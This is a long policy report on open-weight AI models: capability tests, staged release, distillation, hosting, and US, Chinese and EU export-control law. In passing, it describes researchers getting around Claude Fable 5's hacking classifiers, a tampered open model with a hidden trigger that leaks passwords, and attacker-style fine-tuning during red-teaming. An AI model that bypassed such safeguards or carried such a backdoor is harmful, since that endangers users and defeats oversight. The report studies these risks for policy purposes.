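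The filtered models did little better than guessing on test questions about dangerous biology, but did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models still learned this material much less readily than models whose developers had added protections only after the main training.

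This is probably the most promising evidence that a protection can survive release, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, and anyone who downloads a model can connect it to a search engine. The models were also small, and the tests measured knowledge, not success in a laboratory. Filtering suits biology because the dangerous facts are in a fairly small set of specialist documents. It would work much less well for hacking, because exploiting software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it.

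### Testing before release

OpenAI removed some hazardous biology text from the training data of gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. Before release, its researchers also tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, since someone with bad intentions could do the same after downloading it. They trained it on hacking competitions and on biology tasks with access to a web browser.

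The altered model still performed worse than o3, OpenAI's hosted model, which the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both biology and hacking. Compared with other open-weight models, it added slightly to what people could already do in biology and added little or nothing in hacking. OpenAI concluded that the release was acceptable.

Testing a model after altering it as an attacker might is much more informative than checking whether it refuses harmful requests. But the comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 had outscored most of the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. The comparison with other open models measures marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do by other means. A series of releases can add substantial risk even when each company truthfully reports that its own added little.

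Governments have begun to test open models too. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the weights were due for release. They gave the model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It never produced an exploit that would let an attacker run any code they liked, while the strongest models produced one for about 20 of the flaws.

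Kimi K3 also completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on an undefended company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In one attempt out of ten, it completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model's built-in protections did not prevent these attempts.

These government tests were less severe than OpenAI's. AISI thinks its usual methods slightly underestimate what open models can do, because its staff do not tune each model to perform at its best. In any case, neither government could have delayed a Chinese company's release. The underlying problem, according to Özcan and colleagues, is that one company may freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

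### Staged release and hosted access

OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019. The model wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and OpenAI initially withheld the full version of 1.5 billion parameters because people might use it for fake news, spam or impersonation. In February it published a version less than a tenth of that size, followed by larger ones in May and August, while outside researchers studied possible misuse. It released the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

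In August two graduate students from Brown University had already released their own version of the full model, which they said took about $50,000 worth of computing. Withholding a model therefore limits access only until somebody else trains a similar one. The feared wave of fake text did not follow either release, so the episode does not show whether the delay prevented any harm. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, but somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later.

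Some developers now offer hosted access to a model before publishing its weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, Z.ai tested the model with vetted security partners, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, and then released it under a licence that allows almost any use. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Two weeks may be enough to correct some of a model's behaviour, but it gives other organisations very little time to fix their software.

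DeepSeek adopted a more formal policy in December 2026. According to Inc. Russia, the company will assess whether each new model could help with cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons or mass manipulation, and whether humans could lose control of it.

| Level | How the model compares with others | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open models | Standard checks |
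| L2 | Equal to or better than the best open models, but weaker than the best closed ones | Further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or better than the best closed models in at least one dangerous area | Evidence of a sufficient margin of safety |

If an L3 model fails, DeepSeek may delay it, limit some of its abilities or release a different version. It will decide about hosted access separately, so it could still sell access to a model without releasing the weights.

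The policy is a real change for a company that became popular through openness, but the company judges its own models and defines danger by comparison with other developers' models. When a rival publishes a stronger model, one of the company's models can drop to a lower risk level without becoming less dangerous.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that publishes open models and sells tools for customising them, proposes a broader test in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The test would cover both whether a model is safe and whether the outside world is ready for it, and the release decision would be the "most open option the evidence supports". This avoids judging a model's danger only by comparison with competing models, but somebody must decide when hospitals, software companies and governments are ready.

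### How long a capability stays closed

If strong models appear first in closed form, defenders have some time to prepare before anyone can download an equivalent. Several organisations have estimated this lag, usually by finding the most recent closed model that an open one can match. The newest estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, dates from 16 October 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives separate results for general and cyber ability.

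| Published | Tester | Open model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, with some non-public tests | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | The best one available on each day since January | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks | About 4 months |
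| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because the testers define "matching" differently. Epoch AI recalculated its scores many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, so the open model only had to avoid being clearly worse. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, its average estimate rose from four months to six.

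The measured gap between open and closed models depends even more on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models about two months old, while CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On a well-known public test of fixing software, V4 Pro solved 74 per cent of the problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81 per cent. On a non-public test of translating programs between languages, the scores were 44 and 78 per cent. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and the post *How far behind are open models* estimates that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the companies that host open models for testers sometimes run them badly.

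Some of the remaining difference comes from subject matter. On short, separate cyber tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as closed models released four months earlier. In a long simulated attack, which required planning and carrying out many steps, the lag was nearly seven months. AISI considers this result weaker because it comes from fewer tests. CAISI's figure also covers only one model, V4 Pro, and other open models were better at hacking.

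Press accounts can make the gap look even smaller. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Kimi K3's debut, when the model had beaten the leading American systems in a ranking of web-page coding. Six days later, the British and American governments published cyber test results that were much less favorable to the model. The ranking and the test results can both be accurate because they measured different skills.

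It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed by its estimates. Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Epoch AI also notes that companies do not always release their best models, so the true gap may be larger than public comparisons can show. A lag of four to eight months seems a reasonable assumption for planning, though AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

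Distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, may help explain why the lag is so short. It costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Hosted access therefore does not fully contain a model's abilities, since any answer a provider sells can be used to train another model.

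Providers can watch for bulk collection of a model's answers and hide its intermediate reasoning, but they cannot stop selling answers, which others can use to train their own models (distillation). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. The imitated models may have refused such requests, leaving no answers to copy, but nobody has shown that this happened.

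### After release

Once the weights are public, most people get them from a hosting site. The largest, Hugging Face, held more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. A site can remove a model. In 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of one trained on a notoriously abusive message board, but copies remained elsewhere.

Sites can do more to protect users from altered copies. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers modified an open model so that a hidden trigger made it reveal a project's passwords. Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to check a cryptographic signature that shows whether a file matches the original. Signatures help users avoid tampered models but don't stop people from misusing a genuine one.

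Cloud companies have more influence because the largest models do not fit on ordinary computers. A model's weights need roughly one gigabyte of memory per billion parameters when each parameter is stored in eight bits. Using four bits instead halves the memory and usually makes the model slightly worse. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory and costs roughly $30,000.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware for the 4-bit version |
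|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 117 GB | 59 GB | One H200 |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 320 GB | 160 GB | Two H200s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | At least ten H200s |

Kimi K3's size is from Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Running each model takes more memory than the table lists, because the memory must also hold the conversation.

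The hardware to run Kimi K3 would cost at least $300,000 to buy, but a user can rent it or pay a cloud company for each answer. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that Amazon, Microsoft and many smaller firms host open models. These firms could check customers and refuse suspicious requests, much as DNA synthesis companies do. But hosts compete mainly on price, and some promise not to keep records of customers' requests. A criminal could also avoid hosts by waiting for a model that runs on a home computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year or less.

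The last point of control is the harmful act itself. Somebody who gets advice on a pathogen from a downloaded model still needs DNA, equipment and laboratory skill, so screening DNA orders remains useful even if the weights spread. Hacking has no such physical step, so defenders mostly have to fix flaws before attackers use them.

Open models can also help with defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French safety organisation, thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

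An Epoch AI study of the Firefox browser, published on 29 October 2026, supports Papadatos's point about speed. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and anyone who studies the fix can work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers could reduce this risk by delivering updates sooner after publishing a fix. Organisations that take months to install updates would remain exposed for much longer.

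## Legal controls on AI models in the United States, China and Europe

American export controls on chips can slow the training of a new model, but they do not restrict what a company does with the model afterwards. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to add such a restriction through its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended export licensing from chips to the weights of the most powerful models.

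### The American rule of January 2025

The rule applied only to unpublished weights of models whose training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about seventeen times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to most foreign countries, but foreign customers could still have used the models through hosted access. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that the rule also set security conditions for storing the most advanced models.

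The rule exempted published weights, in keeping with the general exclusion for published information. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, because a foreign buyer who was refused a licence could download the better model. Each release of a strong open model would therefore have freed some closed models from control. This was a sensible response to foreign availability, but it narrowed the rule's effect. Companies already guard their closed weights for commercial reasons, so licensing would have mattered mainly when they wanted to run a model in a foreign data centre, and the security conditions would have mattered mainly for preventing theft.

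Most of the industry's complaints concerned the rule's much larger section on chips. Companies had 120 days to prepare before the requirements were due to take effect on 15 May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". As a result, nobody had to apply for a licence to export weights under the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS, the licensing office, told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement.

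### The order of 12 June 2026

Thirteen months later the same administration went further than the rule it had abandoned. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for requests connected with hacking and pass them to an older model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer built-in protections, and Anthropic offered it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access to Mythos models through the programme.

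Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, then found a way around Fable's protections, and the government learned of their report. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could access either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says the company had roughly ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationalities that quickly, or reliably at all, so it shut down both models for everyone.

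The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the government's account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon workable, and that officials resorted to export controls only after Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its faults, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

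Anthropic later tested eight other models on the one example in which Fable had written code to exploit a flaw. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all eight could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order denied foreign hackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, at least in the Amazon example. But Anthropic had a large financial stake in the result, and officials may have worried less about that example than about what a better version of the technique could extract.

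Lutnick relented in two stages. On 26 June he let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change the scope of the requirement. OpenAI, which had received a request but no such letter, released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners.

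The government narrowed the requirement on 26 June and withdrew it completely four days later, though accounts of the second stage differ. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that the models no longer needed a licence for any kind of export, including deemed exports (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Bove (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that the controls "had been relaxed", which would fit the letter of 26 June.

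The withdrawal came with conditions. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman's Reuters report on the letter. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organisations. Anthropic kept consulting officials about who else should have it, although the company no longer needed a licence to give it to anyone.

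In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). BIS may consult the Defense, Energy and State departments about an order for pressure gauges, so it is odd that a decision that shut off a commercial product worldwide needed less consultation, even if acting quickly was part of the aim.

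### Is hosted access an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a company that a particular export now needs a licence. BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of chip equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

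The letter relied on two legal provisions. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5's reported hacking ability gave officials some factual basis for concern about those services. That concern would justify requiring a licence for China much better than it would for Canada.

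The harder legal question is whether Anthropic had exported anything. Giving a foreigner a copy of the weights would probably count as an export, but customers with hosted access never receive a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. Mayer Brown cites BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that using software on somebody else's computer is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

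The government's best reply is that selling a model's answers may indirectly transfer much of the technology through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, yet the same regulations expressly exclude object code from the rules on deemed exports. This analogy is good as a reading of the rules but weaker as a policy argument, because distilling a model appears to be much more practical than rebuilding a large program from its object code.

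Rozenshtein also considers the theory that each answer might itself be controlled technology. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the customer plainly receives the answer. But it would justify requiring licenses only for dangerous answers, while the letter covered the models as a whole, including the help they gave with spreadsheets. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and the two sides disputed whether they could.

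In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take it as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. That is a fair inference, though judges tend to give little weight to bills that Congress has not passed. The bill also concerns remote use of items already subject to export rules, and published weights normally are not.

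According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, Anthropic might also have argued that the published exclusion applied because so many people used the model. This argument seems weak, because if customers of a hosted model receive no technology, offering the model to the public cannot have published the technology either.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order. It argued that the order exceeded the department's powers under the export statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also claimed that the model and its answers count as "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so there was little left for a judge to cancel,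 and no ruling on these arguments seems to have followed. Bernstein's encryption case ended in much the same way.

BIS has since turned to regulating remote use of chips, where its powers over the hardware are much clearer. On 16 November 2026 it finalised a rule to stop buyers from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries, with new licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026).

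### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding forty technologies, twenty-three of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal, Announcement 48, would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other seventeen.

The most important entry covers the core technology of large models, which includes weights, saved copies from training, source code and methods for faster training. A model qualifies if it meets any one of three tests:

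| Test | Chinese models it would cover |
|---|---|
| At least 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | None so far; the largest used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Among the world's top ten | Depends on the ranking |

The examples come from ChinaTalk (2026), which relies on Epoch AI's estimates. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) implies that the size test applies only to models trained on sensitive data. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal reads the draft as making training data a separate reason for control, and its account is more detailed and probably more reliable.

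The operations test matches the abandoned American one and would cover no models for now, because Chinese developers are short of chips. The parameter test is better suited to these developers, who often build models that use only a small fraction of their parameters on any one request. A very large model of this kind takes less computation to train than its size suggests. But a developer could choose to stay just below 2 trillion parameters, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the American limit. That might come to mean building much smaller models than developers want. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

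The ranking test could extend the licence requirement to much smaller models, such as GLM-5.3. The ministries would accept leading Chinese or foreign testers' rankings of overall performance, specialised skills, or even safety, efficiency or number of requests served, but they do not name the rankings that count. A popular but mediocre model might therefore need a licence, and a dangerous one might stop needing it once ten others ranked above it. DeepSeek's release policy has a similar weakness because it also compares a model with its competitors.

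Training data can also trigger the controls. The draft bans the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls core data, and requires a licence for those trained on important data, which officials define broadly as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that a model is exempt from this licence requirement if anyone can lawfully obtain the important data. It is also exempt if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and the developer meets several other conditions, one of which is that the model does not reproduce the data. Developers would find it difficult to measure such a small share of trillions of words of text, and officials would find it even harder.

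The ministries also want to ban the export of some AI systems that write malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Exporting AI tools that find software flaws would require only a licence, presumably because defenders use them too.

The Chinese ministries took the opposite view from Lutnick on hosted access. The commerce ministry said that foreigners could keep using restricted models through apps, websites and online services without a licence. Putting a covered model on computers abroad would count as an export, although a Chinese company that did so on its own foreign equipment could get a licence automatically. China proposes to control copies of the weights but not the sale of answers, even though rivals can use those answers to train their own models.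 This may be partly because Chinese companies earn money by selling answers to foreign customers.

The Chinese draft does not cover technology that is already public, so nobody would need a licence for the published weights of Kimi K3. A developer does appear to need a licence before publishing the weights of a new model above one of the thresholds. This is the main difference from American law, which lets the owner decide whether to publish.

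The effect of this depends on the licence. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the commerce ministry promised to clear open-source releases as soon as developers filed the papers. If so, the rule would work much like the notification requirement the United States adopted for encryption source code in 2000. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the *South China Morning Post* that it was unclear what the promise would mean in practice. The ministry could also later stop clearing releases automatically, and by then it would have a list of everyone who had applied.

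One requirement has been in force since 16 October. Exporters must register with the commerce ministry before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let its owner come under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. The requirement also covers deals already under way. ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign control with Manus, a Chinese-founded company in Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but Chinese regulators had the deal reversed. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which might mean the free release of model weights. Akin wrote on 20 November that it was still unsettled which activities companies must register.

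### After the consultation

The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal, and no final catalogue seems to have appeared since.

Some Chinese AI companies restricted their models without waiting for the proposed export ban to become final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. ChinaTalk had expected the draft rules to lead some developers to publish models sooner instead, since the rules would not apply to models published before they became final.

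The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the draft influenced these decisions. A developer might have reached the same decision without it, for commercial or safety reasons. Alibaba can earn more from a model that customers have to rent. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would soon be able to do real harm, and a month earlier the American security company CrowdStrike had reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in fourteen countries. If the caution lasts, it would limit open weights more than any American rule has so far, because many of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

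### The European Union's thresholds

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not require a licence to publish a model's weights. It does impose duties on anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for it. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model to businesses that build on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

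Open models get a partial exemption. If the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the provider publishes the weights along with information on the architecture and use, only the last two duties apply. The reasoning is that people who have the weights can examine the model, although they can learn little from them about the text used to train it. European Commission guidelines issued in July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use, so some models loosely called open get no exemption.

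The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though a provider may argue that its model is less capable than its amount of training would suggest. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if it is unusually capable. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Publishing the weights removes none of these duties, although protecting the model against theft then has little purpose because anyone can download it.

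The European threshold is a tenth of the number of operations set in the American and Chinese tests. Epoch AI's estimates put the largest Chinese models above it and Kimi K2.5 below it. The European rules therefore cover some open models that neither of the other tests would.

| Measure | Models covered | Hosted access | Publishing new weights | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025 | Closed models from 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No licence | Exempt | Never enforced |
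| US letter, June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence for any foreign national | Did not arise | Withdrawn |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | From 10<sup>26</sup> operations or 2 trillion parameters, or in the top ten | No licence | Licence, said to be automatic | Draft, with registration in force |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with more duties above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Same duties as other releases | Allowed, with fewer duties below 10<sup>25</sup> | In force |

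From August 2026 the Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that hosts its model for customers can obey such an order within hours, as Anthropic showed in June, but the publisher of an open model could not, because other people's copies would remain in use. For open models, the testing the Act requires before release is therefore much more useful than the Commission's powers afterwards. But that testing depends on developers, who may have no office, staff or revenue in Europe against which the Commission could enforce a fine.

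### American proposals on open weights

In the United States, the debate since July 2026 has been mostly about models from China. Many large technology companies signed an open letter opposing regulation of open-weight models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their names later. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the signatories have a business interest in such models. Microsoft and Google sell access to them, and many supporters would like to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic's hold on the market.

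At the same time, the White House was preparing to restrict Chinese open models and preferred banning particular models to banning all of them, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by The Decoder. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions, which in OpenAI's case contradicts the letter it had signed. Both companies lose customers to cheaper Chinese models. Their warnings could still be correct, but a government that relied on them would be taking advice from companies that stand to gain from the restrictions.

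Export law is of little use for such a ban because the models come from abroad. Executive Order 13873 allows the government to block foreign technology that an adversary might exploit. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds the order a bad fit for Anthropic because it concerns imports and foreign adversaries. For the same reason, it would be a fairly good fit for Kimi or DeepSeek. But the order rests on emergency powers that Congress has barred presidents from using against informational materials. In 2020, federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly for that reason, and a developer could argue that model weights deserve the same protection.

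Congress could avoid this difficulty with a new statute, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025 because the app sent Americans' personal data to a company under Chinese control. Running Kimi K3 on an American server sends no data to China, so the government would need another justification, such as hidden flaws in the model or its usefulness to hackers.

A selective ban would work best against cloud companies, because they are easy to find, they have licences to lose, and most people need them to run the largest Chinese models. It would do little about copies that Americans have already downloaded and nothing about copies in other countries, where a foreign hacker would presumably keep one. It would also deprive law-abiding American users of models such as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to defend itself in July.

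## Which precedent fits open-weight AI

Supporters and opponents of limits on open-weight models both appeal to earlier technologies, usually nuclear technology, biology or encryption. The table compares these technologies with open weights. Fissile material here means the enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb.

| | Fissile material | Pathogens | Encryption software | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
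| **Scarce physical input** | The material itself | Very little, since microbes grow from a small sample | None | Chips, in large numbers to train a model but far fewer to run it |
| **Detectability** | Good at declared plants, poor at small secret ones | Poor, because weapons work resembles medical work | Poor | Good for the largest data centres, poor for a downloaded copy |
| **Need for tacit knowledge** | High | High, though AI advice may reduce it | Low for users | Low for running a model, but some misuse needs other skills |
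| **Ease of copying** | Nobody can copy it | Easy for someone with a live sample and laboratory skill | Almost free | Almost free |
| **Possibility of recall** | Governments can count it and remove it | Governments can destroy stocks but cannot recall an outbreak | None | None |
| **Agreement on the danger** | Broad | Broad about weapons, weak about research | Weak | Weak |

Once a developer has published a model's weights, they resemble encryption software, because anyone can copy them and nobody can take them back. Before publication, the model is more like fissile material, because few organisations can make one and the largest data centres are hard to hide. A precedent that fits one of these stages may therefore not fit the other.

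### The nuclear precedent

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They address four different problems: early attempts to control a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety rules. A writer can therefore argue that AI companies should report accidents, as nuclear power stations do, without thinking that AI models are like bombs.

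One of the most ambitious proposals is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. In Hatz's summary, rival powers would deter one another from seeking dominance through AI, because each could attack the others' AI infrastructure. The United States would also strengthen its AI industry, and governments would keep dangerous AI from rogue actors by controlling chips, protecting weights against theft and making models harder to misuse.

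This last part, nonproliferation, matters most for open weights. A terrorist group cannot train a leading model, just as it cannot enrich uranium, so it has to get one from someone who can. The few governments and companies that can train one share an interest in keeping it from everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty while they were aiming missiles at each other, so nonproliferation does not require friendly relations between the United States and China.

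It does require them to stop their companies from publishing model weights. No nuclear power has offered plutonium to the public, but Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 for free eleven days after announcing the model. Some advocates of chip controls accept this difference. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who argued for such controls in detail in 2024, saw no direct nuclear parallel to releasing trained weights.

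AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three other reasons to reject the comparison. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. No input to AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium, because smugglers already move chips and Chinese companies may learn to make the best ones. Even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while an old AI model is just less useful than a new one. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and designs, so a shortage of chips holds them back less.

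In one respect, the difference between bombs and models favours controls. A control that delays a country's first bomb has failed once the bomb exists. But if a model's danger depends on how it compares with current defences, keeping attackers six months behind is useful for as long as the gap lasts. The objection about inputs is harder to answer. Chips are still a bottleneck, because the leading manufacturer relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But this bottleneck only limits who can train new models, and does not stop people from downloading models that have already been released.

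Hatz thinks critics of the nuclear comparison overlook many of its uses. Researchers also use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn from failures, and to get bold ideas considered. They cite the failed Baruch Plan, for example, as a reason to avoid schemes that would lock in one country's lead. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to fault, since even a bad fit counts as a lesson. Hatz also chose works that set out to learn from nuclear history, so the review cannot show how often that history is a poor guide.

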